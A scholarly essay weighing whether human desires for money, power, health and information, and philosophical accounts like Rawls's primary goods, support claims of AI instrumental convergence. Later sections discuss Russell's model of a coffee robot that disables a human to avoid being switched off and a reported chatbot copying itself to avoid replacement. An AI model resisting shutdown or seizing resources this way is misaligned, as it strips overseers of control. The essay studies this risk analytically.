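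For *Who wants Power?*, Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025) recruited 1,800 people in six countries. For each person, they looked for two ways of dividing money between a pair of strangers that the person liked equally well, then asked what the person would pay to choose between the two instead of leaving the choice to somebody else. A person who wanted power only as a means should have paid nothing, because they had nothing to gain from either outcome. Of the 1,514 people for whom the researchers found such a pair, 39.8% paid nothing, 41.4% were willing to pay for the choice, and 18.8% were willing to pay to avoid it.

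The 39.8% behaved as instrumental reasoners should, because they wouldn't buy power that did nothing for them. The 41.4% want power at least slightly as a final goal, which makes their careers weaker evidence. When such a person becomes a manager or runs for office, we can't tell how much of the effort comes from needing power for some other project.

Power usually brings both influence over other people and freedom from their decisions. Psychologists tried to separate the two in nine studies across Europe, the United States and India. The more people experienced power as independence, the more they wanted it, but experiencing it as influence did not predict how much they wanted it. Gaining independence also satisfied the desire for power, while gaining influence did not. Neri and Rommeswinkel's *Decision Rights* reached a similar conclusion. Most participants in its experiment valued the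 right to make a decision because they disliked letting others interfere, and few because they enjoyed power or having a choice. *Power and Choice* proposes that power over others and freedom to choose are substitutes, because both give people a sense of personal control.

The payment experiments are consistent with these results because the economists deliberately removed independence as a reason to buy power. No one else could affect the buyer's own earnings, so the experiments could detect only a desire for power for other reasons. That desire exists but is modest, since the people in the six-country study who would pay for power gave up about 8% of their endowment for it. The nine studies are better evidence about why people want power in ordinary life, where they can seldom get independence without it.

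Independence is also a better example of a convergent means than power over other people. A novelist, a missionary and a property developer can all get further if nobody can veto their plans, but ruling over others helps only some of them. The nine studies don't quite show that people want independence as a means, though. A desire can fade once it is met, as hunger does after a meal, without its object being a means to something else. People may want independence just because they dislike being told what to do.

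### Health and staying alive

The desire to be healthy and go on living is probably the weakest human example as evidence of means-end reasoning, though it looks like the strongest because almost everyone has it. People may want health and survival for their own sake, just as someone running out of a burning house may be acting from fear rather than thinking about their other goals.

Statisticians measure how strongly an observation supports a claim with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. People would almost certainly flee a fire if they valued survival as a means to their other aims, but they would also almost certainly flee if they simply didn't want to die. Both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is too, and seeing one person flee, or even ten thousand, should hardly change our confidence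 that people value survival as a means.

We would learn more from someone for whom staying alive no longer serves a purpose. A ninety-year-old widower with his affairs in order and nothing in particular left to do will usually keep taking his heart pills, which suggests that he valued life for its own sake all along. Health is still useful to people with plans. In the economist Michael Grossman's well-known model, health is both something people enjoy and an investment that gives them more days to work and do other things. If nearly everyone has both motives, we can't infer from the near-universal wish for health how strong the investment motive is.

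Some people knowingly give up health or life for another aim. Several thousand Americans a year donate a kidney while they are alive, accepting the risks of surgery and a slightly higher chance of kidney failure later. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, even when doctors tell them they may die. People like these still want health, but they want something else more. Kidney donors, for example, go through weeks of tests to make sure the operation is unlikely to do them much harm.

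In the 1980s and 1990s, the physician Robert Goldman asked elite athletes whether they would take a drug that guaranteed them victory but would kill them within five years. About half reportedly said yes. When James Connor and colleagues put the question to 212 athletes at a track-and-field event, only 2 accepted. Thirteen accepted if the drug was legal but still fatal, and 25 if it was illegal but harmless. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what people would do, and the two surveys differ so much that Goldman's figure deserves little trust. The newer survey suggests that hardly anyone would trade their life for success, even among people who have made large sacrifices for sport.

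Hunger strikers are a more serious problem for the claim that survival serves every aim. In 1981 ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved to death in a campaign for treatment as political prisoners. The campaign relied on their readiness to die, and a striker who secretly ate would have lived longer but wrecked the protest if discovered. Omohundro's chess robot can't play once it is switched off, but some human aims can still be achieved after the person dies, and a few depend on the death. Such cases are rare, so they barely weaken the claim that survival helps with a wide range of goals, but they do refute the claim that it helps people whatever their aims.

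### Information that costs nothing

For information, unlike money and health, we can start from a proof. In 1967 the British mathematician I. J. Good published a theorem stating that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The theorem is about what helps an agent realize its goals, and it doesn't depend on how people behave.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.4. Carrying it is worth 6 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but has to lug it around. Leaving it at home is worth 10 if the day is dry and 0 if it rains.

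| | Dry (0.6) | Rain (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave it at home | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Decide after a perfect forecast | 10 (leaves it) | 6 (takes it) | 8.4 |

Without a forecast, taking the umbrella and leaving it are each worth 6 on average. With a perfect forecast, the walker leaves the umbrella on dry days and takes it on wet ones, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 on average. The forecast is therefore worth 2.4, and the walker should be willing to give up as much as that to get it.

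An imperfect forecast can still help. Suppose it is right 80% of the time on both rainy and dry days. It will predict rain on 44% of days, and on those days the chance of rain is about 73%, so the walker takes the umbrella and gets 6. On the other 56% of days the chance of staying dry is about 86%, so leaving the umbrella is worth about 8.6. The average is 7.44, which is 1.44 more than the walker would get without the forecast.

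The general proof is short. Call the possible acts a, the possible states of the world s, and the possible messages x. Without the information, the agent gets

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

and with it, the agent can choose again after each message:

V₁ = Σₓ P(x) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | x) U(a, s)

An agent who hears the message can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, which gives V₀ on average. Choosing the best act after each message can't do worse on average, so V₁ is at least V₀. It is greater if some message that might arrive would make a different act better. If no message would, V₁ equals V₀ and the information has no value to the agent.

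Good's result assumes that the information is free and takes no time or attention to get. It also assumes that the agent will revise its probabilities correctly when the message arrives, will choose the act with the highest expected value, and is sure in advance that it will do both. Learning the message must not change the weather, the available options or other people's behaviour. The agent must also care only about what it does and what the world is like, not about whether it knows. In most of the cases Bostrom gives where ignorance is sensible, one of these assumptions fails.

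People break the last assumption more often than the others. Suppose hearing a forecast of rain would spoil the walker's morning, a loss of 7. The walker would hear that forecast on 40% of days, so the expected loss is 2.8, which is more than the 2.4 the forecast is worth. This walker does better not to ask. The same is true for any loss greater than 6.

The best-known example of people choosing not to know is Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder that usually begins in middle age. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the gene, and since 1993 a direct genetic test has been able to show whether they do. Before the test existed, most people at risk told researchers that they would take one, but most haven't. A consortium of British clinics estimated that about 17% of people at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014.

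No treatment in those years could slow the disease, but a test result could still affect people's plans, because they plan careers, children and savings around the number of healthy years they expect to have. The economist Emily Oster and two colleagues found that people at risk who hadn't taken the test made choices such as when to retire much as if they didn't have the disease, while people who knew they had it chose quite differently. The low uptake would fit Good's theorem if the result were useless, but it would have changed some decisions, and many people still didn't want it. They seem to value being able to hope, and to be willing to plan badly to keep it. Whether or not that is wise, their peace of mind is a final goal that information can damage.

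The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Rocio Garcia-Retamero found the same reluctance across a much wider range of topics. They asked representative samples of adults in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know about future events, such as when their partner would die and whether their marriage would end in divorce. Between 85% and 90% would rather not know about the bad events, between 40% and 70% would rather not know about the pleasant ones, and only about 1% wanted to know everything. The offers were hypothetical and some of the knowledge would have been useless, but a person who knew their marriage would fail could do a great deal about it.

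In another set of experiments, Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff let people pay to avoid a real test for herpes. People were three times as likely to avoid the test for the more feared of the two types of the virus. Ganguly and Tasoff also found that people would pay to learn the result of a lottery early, and were more willing to pay when the prize was larger. Knowing the result early couldn't affect any decision, so it has no value under Good's theorem. People therefore sometimes choose information by whether they expect to enjoy it rather than whether it would help them.

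People look up train times, read reviews before buying a fridge and ask a doctor about a lump, and none of this research shows otherwise. Their desire for information looks most instrumental when the question is practical and the answer isn't frightening.

### How much of "everyone wants these" is true

The claim is roughly true of a great many people. Adults who live with markets and have bills to pay or plans to carry out generally want more money than they have, and they spend, save and cut their hours in ways that make sense if money is a means. Most can also name an amount that would be enough, and people who have reached that amount are exceptions to the claim, as are people who live without markets. A miser does want more money, but for its own sake rather than as a means. Health is as close to a universal want as anything on the list, so we can learn little from it about means and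 ends. Information is widely useful, but far from everyone wants it, and only a minority want power over others when it brings no other benefit.

The best evidence of means-end reasoning comes from ordinary behaviour, such as a non-smoker accepting cigarettes or a volunteer refusing to pay for power that does nothing. In both cases, what people wanted depended on how useful it was. Tycoons and dictators are poor evidence that agents with other aims would seek money or power, even though they look more like the acquisitive machine that Bostrom worries about. They are the people most likely to want money or power for its own sake.

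## Has anyone shown that some goods serve every human aim?

Philosophers were arguing about whether some goods are useful to people whatever they want from life long before anyone made this claim about machines. The best-known list of such goods is in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999), first published in 1971. He called them primary goods, and presumed that every rational person wants them, whatever else they want. The social primary goods are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and a sense of one's own worth. Health, vigour, intelligence and imagination are natural primary goods, because institutions influence who has them but can't hand them out directly.

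Rawls says that these goods normally have a use whatever a person's plan of life, which is close to a claim about goal realization. He also says that a rational person would prefer more of them to less, which is a claim about wants. He does little to defend either claim when he introduces the list. He writes that it "seems evident" that the goods fit the description, and leaves the details to a later chapter on what makes a life go well.

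### Choosing rules without knowing your own aims

Rawls wanted principles of justice that people could accept even though they disagree about how to live. He imagines people choosing the principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, talents and aims from them. This stops them from tilting the rules in their own favour, but it also means they can't ask which society would suit their plans. Instead, they assume that more primary goods, such as liberty and income, would help with whatever plans they turn out to have, so they try to secure as much of these goods as they can.

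Rawls argues that people who did not know their own place in society would choose two principles of justice. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, as extensive as possible. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if positions are open to everyone on fair terms and the inequalities bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. Liberty has priority, so a society may not trade it for higher incomes.

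Rawls also uses primary goods to identify the least advantaged. Suppose there are three societies, each divided into a poorer half and a richer half. In the first, everybody earns $20,000. In the second, the poorer half earn $30,000 and the richer half $60,000. In the third, the poorer half earn $25,000 and the richer half $100,000. If we consider only income, Rawls's principle favours the second society, because its poorer half has the most, although the average income is higher in the third. We can reach this verdict without knowing how happy anyone is or how they spend their money, but we have to assume that $30,000 is better than $25,000 for the people in the poorer half, whatever they want.

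### Whose aims the list suits

Adina Schwartz challenged that assumption in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973). As Adrian Piper summarises the argument in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, if the people behind the veil prefer more wealth to less, they will help to create a society based on that preference. One of them may then discover that she is a socialist and find that society unacceptable.

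Rawls replied to part of this in the original book, saying that people who turn out not to want more of the goods, perhaps for religious reasons, don't have to accept them. Good's theorem about free information rests on the same idea. But the reply works only if having the option changes nothing else. A socialist can give away her own surplus, but she can't opt out of living among people who organise their work and politics around getting richer.

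In a 1973 review, Thomas Nagel made the broader charge that primary goods are not equally valuable for every conception of the good life. He argued that they help people who want to follow their own separate paths more than they help someone who thinks people can live well only in a certain kind of community. For example, a villager might want everyone in the village to keep the same day of rest and share the harvest. Higher incomes and a wider choice of jobs would give every villager more options, and the young people might well use theirs to leave. The villager would have more primary goods but less chance of getting what he wanted. Nagel concluded that the list had an individualistic bias, although Rawls had presented it as neutral.

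Piper points out that these critics all assume that the people behind the veil are real, continuing persons who will remember their choice and may regret it. Rawls's defenders can say that the veil is only a way of setting out an argument, so nobody exists to feel the regret. That reply weakens the story about the woman who discovers that she is a socialist. It is a weaker answer to Nagel, because actual socialists and villagers would have to live under the principles and could still complain that the list favoured other people's aims.

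The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* Two people can have the same income and be able to do very different things with it. One may need a wheelchair and paid help to get to work, while the other takes the bus. Sen added that needs also vary with climate, working conditions and body size, since larger people need more food and clothing. He thought we should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as moving about or taking part in community life. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, had already complained that an equal income doesn't serve people equally well if their needs or tastes differ.

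Sen's objection is consistent with the claim that some goods help everyone realize their goals, since income helps both the person in the wheelchair and the person on the bus. But it shows that knowing only that a good helps everyone tells us little. The good may help one person a great deal and another hardly at all, and how hard it is worth working for depends on how much it helps.

### Rawls changes the basis of the list

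Rawls later agreed that his account of primary goods had been seriously flawed. In the preface to the revised edition, he explains that the original book left it unclear whether something counts as a primary good because of human psychology alone or also because of a moral ideal of the person. He chose the second view and redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens who cooperate with one another over a whole life, "as opposed to their preferences and desires".

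The change shows in small edits to the text. In the 1971 edition, Rawls compares people's situations by things that "they all prefer more of". In the revised edition, the same sentence describes them as things that people "all normally need to carry out their plans". Rawls also removed "powers" from the short list of social goods, which had paired "opportunities and powers". A longer list in a 1982 essay still includes powers, but only those that go with offices and positions of responsibility.

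In the 1982 essay, Rawls instead bases his list of goods on two "moral powers" he ascribes to citizens: a sense of justice, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes life worthwhile. The list contains what people need to develop and use these powers. Freedom of thought and conscience are on it because without them people can't properly examine their own view of the good. Freedom of movement and a choice of occupations let them act on a change of mind. Income and wealth are included because people can exchange them for what they need to achieve a wide range of ends.

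Rawls doesn't draw up his list of primary goods by searching history for final ends that people share and asking which means serve them, because there may be few such ends, or none. He claims only that the goods serve a "sufficiently wide range" of ends, not every end, since some people may want to oppress others for its own sake, and a just society shouldn't help them do it. Even this claim depends on general facts about human abilities and how people rely on one another, so the argument still draws partly on psychology.

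Rawls was less confident in his reply to Sen's and Arrow's objection about serious illness and disability. He set such cases aside by assuming that everyone's capacities fall within a normal range, and hoped that legislators could work out what ordinary medical needs require. If they couldn't, he wrote, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned. He allowed that Sen's notion of capabilities might be an essential complement in the hard cases. But he held that someone who is miserable without expensive wine has no claim to a larger income than someone content with milk, bread and beans, because citizens can adjust their tastes to what they can expect to have.

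Rawls still faced the charge of bias, and in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* he denied that his theory was "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism". He came to accept that any institutions will help some ways of life flourish and cause others to die out, but didn't think this alone made the institutions unfair. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, Nagel describes a similar suspicion about liberalism in general, that its appeals to impartiality disguise a campaign for a secular and individualistic morality. He notes that liberals at least claim to justify toleration to the devout as well as to sceptics.

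Rawls made his list of goods easier to defend by assuming much more about the people it was for. They have two particular abilities, care about exercising them, and are willing to cooperate on fair terms. People with that much in common can be expected to need many of the same things, so the revised theory is no longer evidence that people with every sort of aim want the same goods.

### Why surveys and common sense can't settle it

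No ordinary good serves every aim, because a person can aim to do without it. A monk who takes a vow of poverty, for example, aims to live without wealth. One could claim instead that some goods serve most of the aims people actually have, but then we need to find out what those aims are and how to count them.

Nearly everyone has a use for money, but we can't infer from this that money helps with nearly every aim. Common sense tends to go wrong here because we think about people, and each person has many aims. Suppose that money helped with only 30% of human aims, and that a typical person had ten aims drawn independently from the whole range. The chance that money would help with none of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so about 97% of people would have a use for money even though it was useless for most aims. Real aims aren't independent, since someone who collects vintage cars probably has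 other expensive tastes. This lowers the 97% figure, but the inference still fails.

Rawls's original claim gets some of its plausibility from being about whole plans of life. Even a monk may want the monastery roof to stay up, and repairs take money. If we considered only his desire for poverty, money would just get in the way.

Unlike the thought experiment, a survey is limited by recording what people want in the society they live in. If Schwartz was right, respondents in a society that encourages people to want wealth will want it. Even then, Bain and Bongiorno found that many people name a sum that would be enough, so Rawls's original assumption that everyone prefers more to less is doubtful as a description of people. The survey doesn't affect it as an assumption about what it would be rational to want behind a veil of ignorance.

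### Hobbes on power and Kant on help

We can guarantee that a good serves every aim by defining it as whatever does. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it, so every agent has a reason to press it repeatedly. No real good works like this, but the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes came close to such a definition in *Leviathan* (1651), where he defined a person's power as their present means of obtaining some future apparent good. On that definition, anyone who wants anything in the future has a use for power. Hobbes counted riches, reputation and friends as kinds of power, but his definition leaves open whether any one of them helps with a given aim.

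Hobbes went further and said that all mankind has "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power, that ceaseth only in death". He argued that even people who would be content with a moderate amount, and who don't enjoy dominating others, must get more because otherwise they can't be sure of keeping what they have. A farmer with enough land for his family may still want his neighbour's hill, because an enemy could attack the farm from there.

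This is a much better argument than the observation that ambitious people want power, because it gives even modest people a reason to seek it. But the farmer needs the hill only if he has dangerous neighbours and no police or courts to protect him. Hobbes thought people could remove the danger by agreeing to obey a sovereign, and that fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life gave them good reason to do so. He also knew that not everyone puts survival first, and remarked that most people would rather risk their lives than go without revenge for an insult.

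Immanuel Kant drew a friendlier conclusion from people's need for one another. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he considers a man who is doing well, sees others struggling, and decides neither to harm them nor to help them. Kant argues that a world where everyone lived by this rule could exist, but the man could not consistently want it, because he will sometimes need other people's sympathy and help. On a common reading of the argument, which Sharadin explains, beings with limited bodies and minds will sometimes need help to achieve their goals, whatever those are, so they have a reason to want to live among people who are disposed to help.

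That claim about instrumental reasons is plausible for almost everyone, but it doesn't yet give anyone a reason to help others. A selfish person would do best if everyone else were helpful and he never had to be. Kant rules this out with a moral requirement that people act only on rules they could will for everyone. Rawls's veil of ignorance has a similar effect, because people who don't know who they will be can't choose a rule that favours themselves.

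The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick suggested that a strong man might weigh up the chances of life and conclude that he would gain more from a world where nobody helped anybody, since helping others would probably burden him more than their help benefited him. Barbara Herman, a modern defender of Kant, replied that the man can't be certain he will never need help, and that he has some ends he can't rationally give up, such as keeping himself alive and able to act. Her reply seems right about human beings, who all begin as infants and can all have strokes. It would be weaker for someone who could be sure of managing alone.

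### From cooperation to catastrophe

Sharadin groups Kant and Rawls with other philosophers who try to show that agents share reasons whatever their particular goals. Christine Korsgaard argues that every rational agent has reason to value their own capacity to have goals, and builds a case for morality on this. Mark Schroeder, who thinks that all reasons for action depend on what people want, suggests that some actions might serve people's desires, whatever they are, which would allow for moral reasons that apply to everybody. Other philosophers similarly argue that everyone has reason to follow the evidence because true beliefs are useful for almost any goal.

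All these arguments are controversial, and all reach welcome conclusions, namely that people have reason to help one another, agree on fair institutions, respect humanity, act morally and believe what the evidence supports. Bostrom also begins with reasons that agents share almost whatever their goals, but concludes that a superintelligence might have reason to take unlimited resources and get rid of people who threaten it. Sharadin then disputes that conclusion because it requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, and the usual theories don't supply the account it needs.

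Sharadin observes that, if Bostrom is right, the hopeful arguments look reassuring only because we assume that other agents will have goals like ours. That explains part of the contrast but not all of it, because people with human goals also fight over land and money. Hobbes drew an alarming conclusion about people living without a government. Piper notes that David Gauthier, a critic of Rawls, argued that people who reasoned instrumentally behind the veil would choose a society in which each person could pursue their own greatest advantage, rather than Rawls's fair society.

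The hopeful arguments also depend on a rough equality of power. Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others, so everyone had something to gain from peace. Rawls assumed that questions of justice arise among people whose abilities are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Kant's prosperous man has to care about other people's goodwill because he may one day need it. The superintelligence that worries Bostrom has no serious competitor. Like Sidgwick's strong man, it might do better without an agreement. It would then have a reason to take other people's share, because resources are useful to everyone.

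## How far does evidence about people carry over to artificial agents?

If the surveys had found that everyone wanted money, health and information as means to their own ends, we would know something about people. To learn anything about machines from that result, we would also have to ask whether people would want these things even if most machines wouldn't.

### What one observation is worth

The broad claim is that almost any capable agent would seek resources, whatever its aims and however it came to exist. A narrower rival claim is that only evolved creatures living in markets would. How much the fact that people want money should change our confidence in the broad claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that fact is under each claim.

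Suppose, using invented numbers, that the probability of people wanting money is 0.98 if the broad claim is true and 0.95 if the narrow one is. Someone who thought the two claims equally likely should multiply odds of 1 to 1 by 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03. The new odds are 1.03 to 1, which is a probability of 1.03 / 2.03, so their confidence in the broad claim rises from 50% to about 51%.

The ratio is so close to 1 because people evolved and live in markets. Someone who believes the narrow claim is almost as confident that people will want money as someone who believes the broad claim, so observing that they do can't settle the disagreement.

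We would have learned more from the opposite finding. If people had turned out not to want money, the two probabilities would be 0.02 and 0.05, the ratio would be 0.4, and confidence in the broad claim would fall from 50% to about 29%. Human counterexamples can therefore matter more than human examples. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says that if you ask a person for a cup of coffee, they don't start piling up the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop them. Her example refutes the claim that every capable agent would behave this way. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, who claims only that a wide range of agents would have reasons to do so. A person fetching coffee also wants to keep their friends and stay out of prison, so we would expect them to show restraint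 on either claim.

The ratio also depends on what the doubter believes instead. A doubter who thinks that agents with different aims would have no means in common might give only a 0.1 chance that nurses, sailors and novelists would all want money. The ratio is then 9.8, which raises even odds to about 91%. The money example is a good reply to that doubter but a poor one to the best-known critics, who already have an explanation of why people want the same things.

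### Eight billion people and one kind of mind

People are not independent tests of the broad claim. Once we know that ninety-nine people want money, we expect the hundredth to want it too, on either claim, so learning that she does changes almost nothing. If the tests were independent, a hundred people who all wanted money would multiply the odds by the ratio of 1.03 a hundred times, which comes to about 22, and confidence in the broad claim would reach 96%.

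Survey statisticians have a formula for samples whose members resemble one another. A sample of n members drawn from one group is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ measures how alike the members of a group are. It is 0 if they have no more in common than strangers from the whole population, and 1 if they are all the same. The population here would be capable agents of every possible kind. If ρ were 0.9, another invented figure, eight billion people would be worth about 1.1 independent agents. Even if it were 0.5, they would be worth only two.

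The reasons people are so alike in wanting money come from the human situation, and a machine might share none of them. People have bodies that need food and shelter, which cost money. They grow old, so they save for the years when they can't work. Their ancestors competed for status and mates, and wealth helps with both. Most people live among others who accept money, and hardly anyone is strong enough to take what they want without paying.

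Human ambitions vary so much that people look like a broader sample of possible minds than they are. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. They seem vastly different to us, but only because we judge differences between minds on a scale that we learned from people. Their brains had the same layers, types of neuron and chemical messengers, and Bostrom calls human minds a "small and fairly tight cluster" among all possible ones. He thinks an alien could easily be more like us than an AI system would be, since the alien would have evolved and might well care about food, injury, predators and its young.

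Yudkowsky argues in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* that any two AI designs might resemble each other less than you resemble a petunia, with which you at least share some ancient molecular machinery. A trillion bits could describe about two to the trillionth power different minds, and each is a possible exception to any claim about all minds, so he advises against making such claims. That advice applies to instrumental convergence, and partly even to Bostrom's more modest claim about a "wide range of final goals", because nobody has sampled that range. We can't survey minds very unlike ours, so we need a reason to think a given means would be useful to them.

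Without a specific reason to think an artificial agent would want something, people tend to go by what they would want themselves. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed giant insects carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists apparently treated attractiveness as a fact about the women and never asked why an insect would be attracted to them. A reader who assumes an artificial agent would want money may be making a similar mistake, because money is useful only to an owner who can spend it on something they want.

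Assuming that AI will behave like people is anthropomorphism, and the writers who worry most about AI warn against it as firmly as their critics do. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page in the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they reject such arguments even when these favour their own side. For example, they reject the argument that AI systems will resent working without pay and turn on humanity. They say a machine can be highly intelligent without the neural circuits that make people vengeful or concerned with fairness.

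### Did evolution make us want power?

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that human goals have a cause that artificial agents need not share. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In our species it came from natural selection, which is competitive, so human reasoning "comes bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. Pinker thinks people who fear a robot takeover have mistaken a circuit in one primate's brain for the nature of intelligence. He argues that a system designed by engineers could just as easily be selfless.

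The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, argued along the same lines in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019). They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal win fights but don't make it want to dominate. They also said that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

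Zador and LeCun also offered evidence that could tell the two explanations apart. If intelligence led to a desire for dominance, cleverer creatures should show more of it. But female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males, who are no cleverer, fight over mates. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals and live mostly alone. Zador and LeCun write that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. They conclude that dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

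This is better evidence than the bare fact that people want things, because it compares creatures that differ. But it concerns domination, which isn't on Bostrom's list. A female elephant with no interest in ruling the herd still looks for water and avoids lions. Pinker makes a human version of the argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he remarks that prophets of doom never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate the world. The philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats the joke in Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, but concedes in a footnote that women also want to stay alive and won't let anybody tamper with their life goals. So the desire to conquer varies between people, while the desires to survive and to keep one's goals hardly vary. But women evolved too, so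 the near-universality of those two desires is no better evidence about machines than the money example was.

Boudry and Pinker accept that machines could acquire such drives if people let them compete and reproduce without supervision. Dan Hendrycks thinks the race between AI companies already amounts to natural selection. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friedrich reply that it looks more like animal domestication, because developers choose to continue the systems that are friendly and obedient.

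The critics are right that we can't infer a drive in machines from a drive in people, and Hinton agrees. In the 2023 talk that Brown reported, he denied that AI has built-in motives like ours and expected it to seek control only as a subgoal. But he doesn't always distinguish drives from subgoals. In a July 2025 lecture, he described an experiment in which a chatbot copied itself to avoid replacement and concluded, according to Quanta Magazine, "They want to survive like we do." By his own account, AI wouldn't want to survive in the same way, because people also want to survive for its own sake.

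### Russell's reply to LeCun

LeCun shared the article on Facebook and argued about it with several well-known AI researchers. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. Russell contributed a small mathematical model with no humanlike motives. It was a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe step-by-step choices by listing the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards.

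In Russell's model, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore better for any p above zero, even one in a million. Russell stressed that the robot has no hatred, emotions or survival instinct, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

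Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they or their protective robots would retaliate. In the model, pressing the button then has its own chance of failure, q, so the robot should press it only if q is smaller than p. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not the natural answer. LeCun objected that designers would add safeguards to the robot's objective, as car makers add brakes. If p is 0.01 and the designers subtract 0.05 from the robot's reward if it harms anyone, pressing the button is worth 0.95 and leaving it alone is worth 0.99, so the robot leaves it alone.

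Both objections change the model, and Russell replied that he had only described the best action in the model as he defined it. The penalty for harming people also shows why he thought the problem was hard, because it doesn't stop the robot from barricading its off-switch, which would be worth 1 again. Zador had suggested an impenetrable force field around the switch as an alternative to killing anyone. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things we are trying to avoid.

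LeCun said that he understood the argument perfectly well, but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". This grants Russell's main point, that a goal can be enough without an evolved drive. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, summed up the remaining disagreement as whether people can make a machine's objectives match what they actually want, and surveys of human wants have no bearing on that. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the debate had asked the right question, which was how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, or that training produces it, given our uncertainty about a machine's objective. Russell's model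 shows that this can happen in one small world, but not how often it would happen in the real one.

LeCun also argued from animals, saying that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate one another. But an orangutan that feeds alone may have little to gain from ruling others, so the example doesn't show that its instrumental goals are weak. Even if they were, that would be a fact about how evolved brains rank their motives. LeCun had argued against inferring a machine's motives from an evolved animal's, but he made that kind of inference himself when the animal was peaceful.

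A robot that wants to survive only so that it can deliver coffee has no reason to survive once it has delivered it. Human survival is a misleading guide here, because a ninety-year-old widower may keep taking his heart pills after his plans are finished. A machine that wanted to survive only to complete a task would let us turn it off afterwards, provided it regarded the task as finished.

### What Russell means by a goal

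A stronger objection to Russell than any LeCun or Zador made is that machines may not have goals in the sense his argument needs. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that we use the word "goal" both for the non-negotiable drives an evolved creature carries into every situation and for a program's narrow target, which applies only in context. A chess engine, for example, does not resist being unplugged when it is about to deliver checkmate.

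Ordinary chess programs ignore the plug, which counts against Omohundro's chess robot as a description of them. But a chess engine ignores the plug because it can only make chess moves and its model of the game contains no plug. Russell's robot has both the switch and the button in its model. The difference that matters is whether a machine can take its own shutdown into account when it plans, and a machine that did not evolve might do that.

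The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an AI would care about its survival only if it had something like a body that would fall apart without constant upkeep and whose parts depend on one another and on the outside world. He imagines a robot that overheats when it works and loses its skills when it rests. He says such a machine would put its own existence before people's requests and would refuse to go to Mars, for example.

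Di Paolo may well be right about what it takes to care about existing, but Russell's argument requires only that the robot choose actions that lead to coffee. A system could be indifferent to its own end and still get around an off-switch. Di Paolo's view would defeat the argument only if pursuing coffee also required the kind of body he describes, and machines already pursue narrower aims without one. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, expected a machine to play without imagination, and was stunned in 1996 when Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". Deep Blue had no passion for chess, a lack that would have ruined a human player. It found the move by searching through possible continuations.

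### People as the only working example

Turner thinks that AI researchers have been too quick to dismiss human evidence. People have long been our one clear example of general intelligences with values, so he argues that anyone wondering how a mind could come to want something should first ask how people come to want things. For example, theorists had puzzled over how to make a machine care about real diamonds, and had started from abstract models of ideal reasoners. But plenty of people care about diamonds, and there must be some true, step-by-step account of how they came to.

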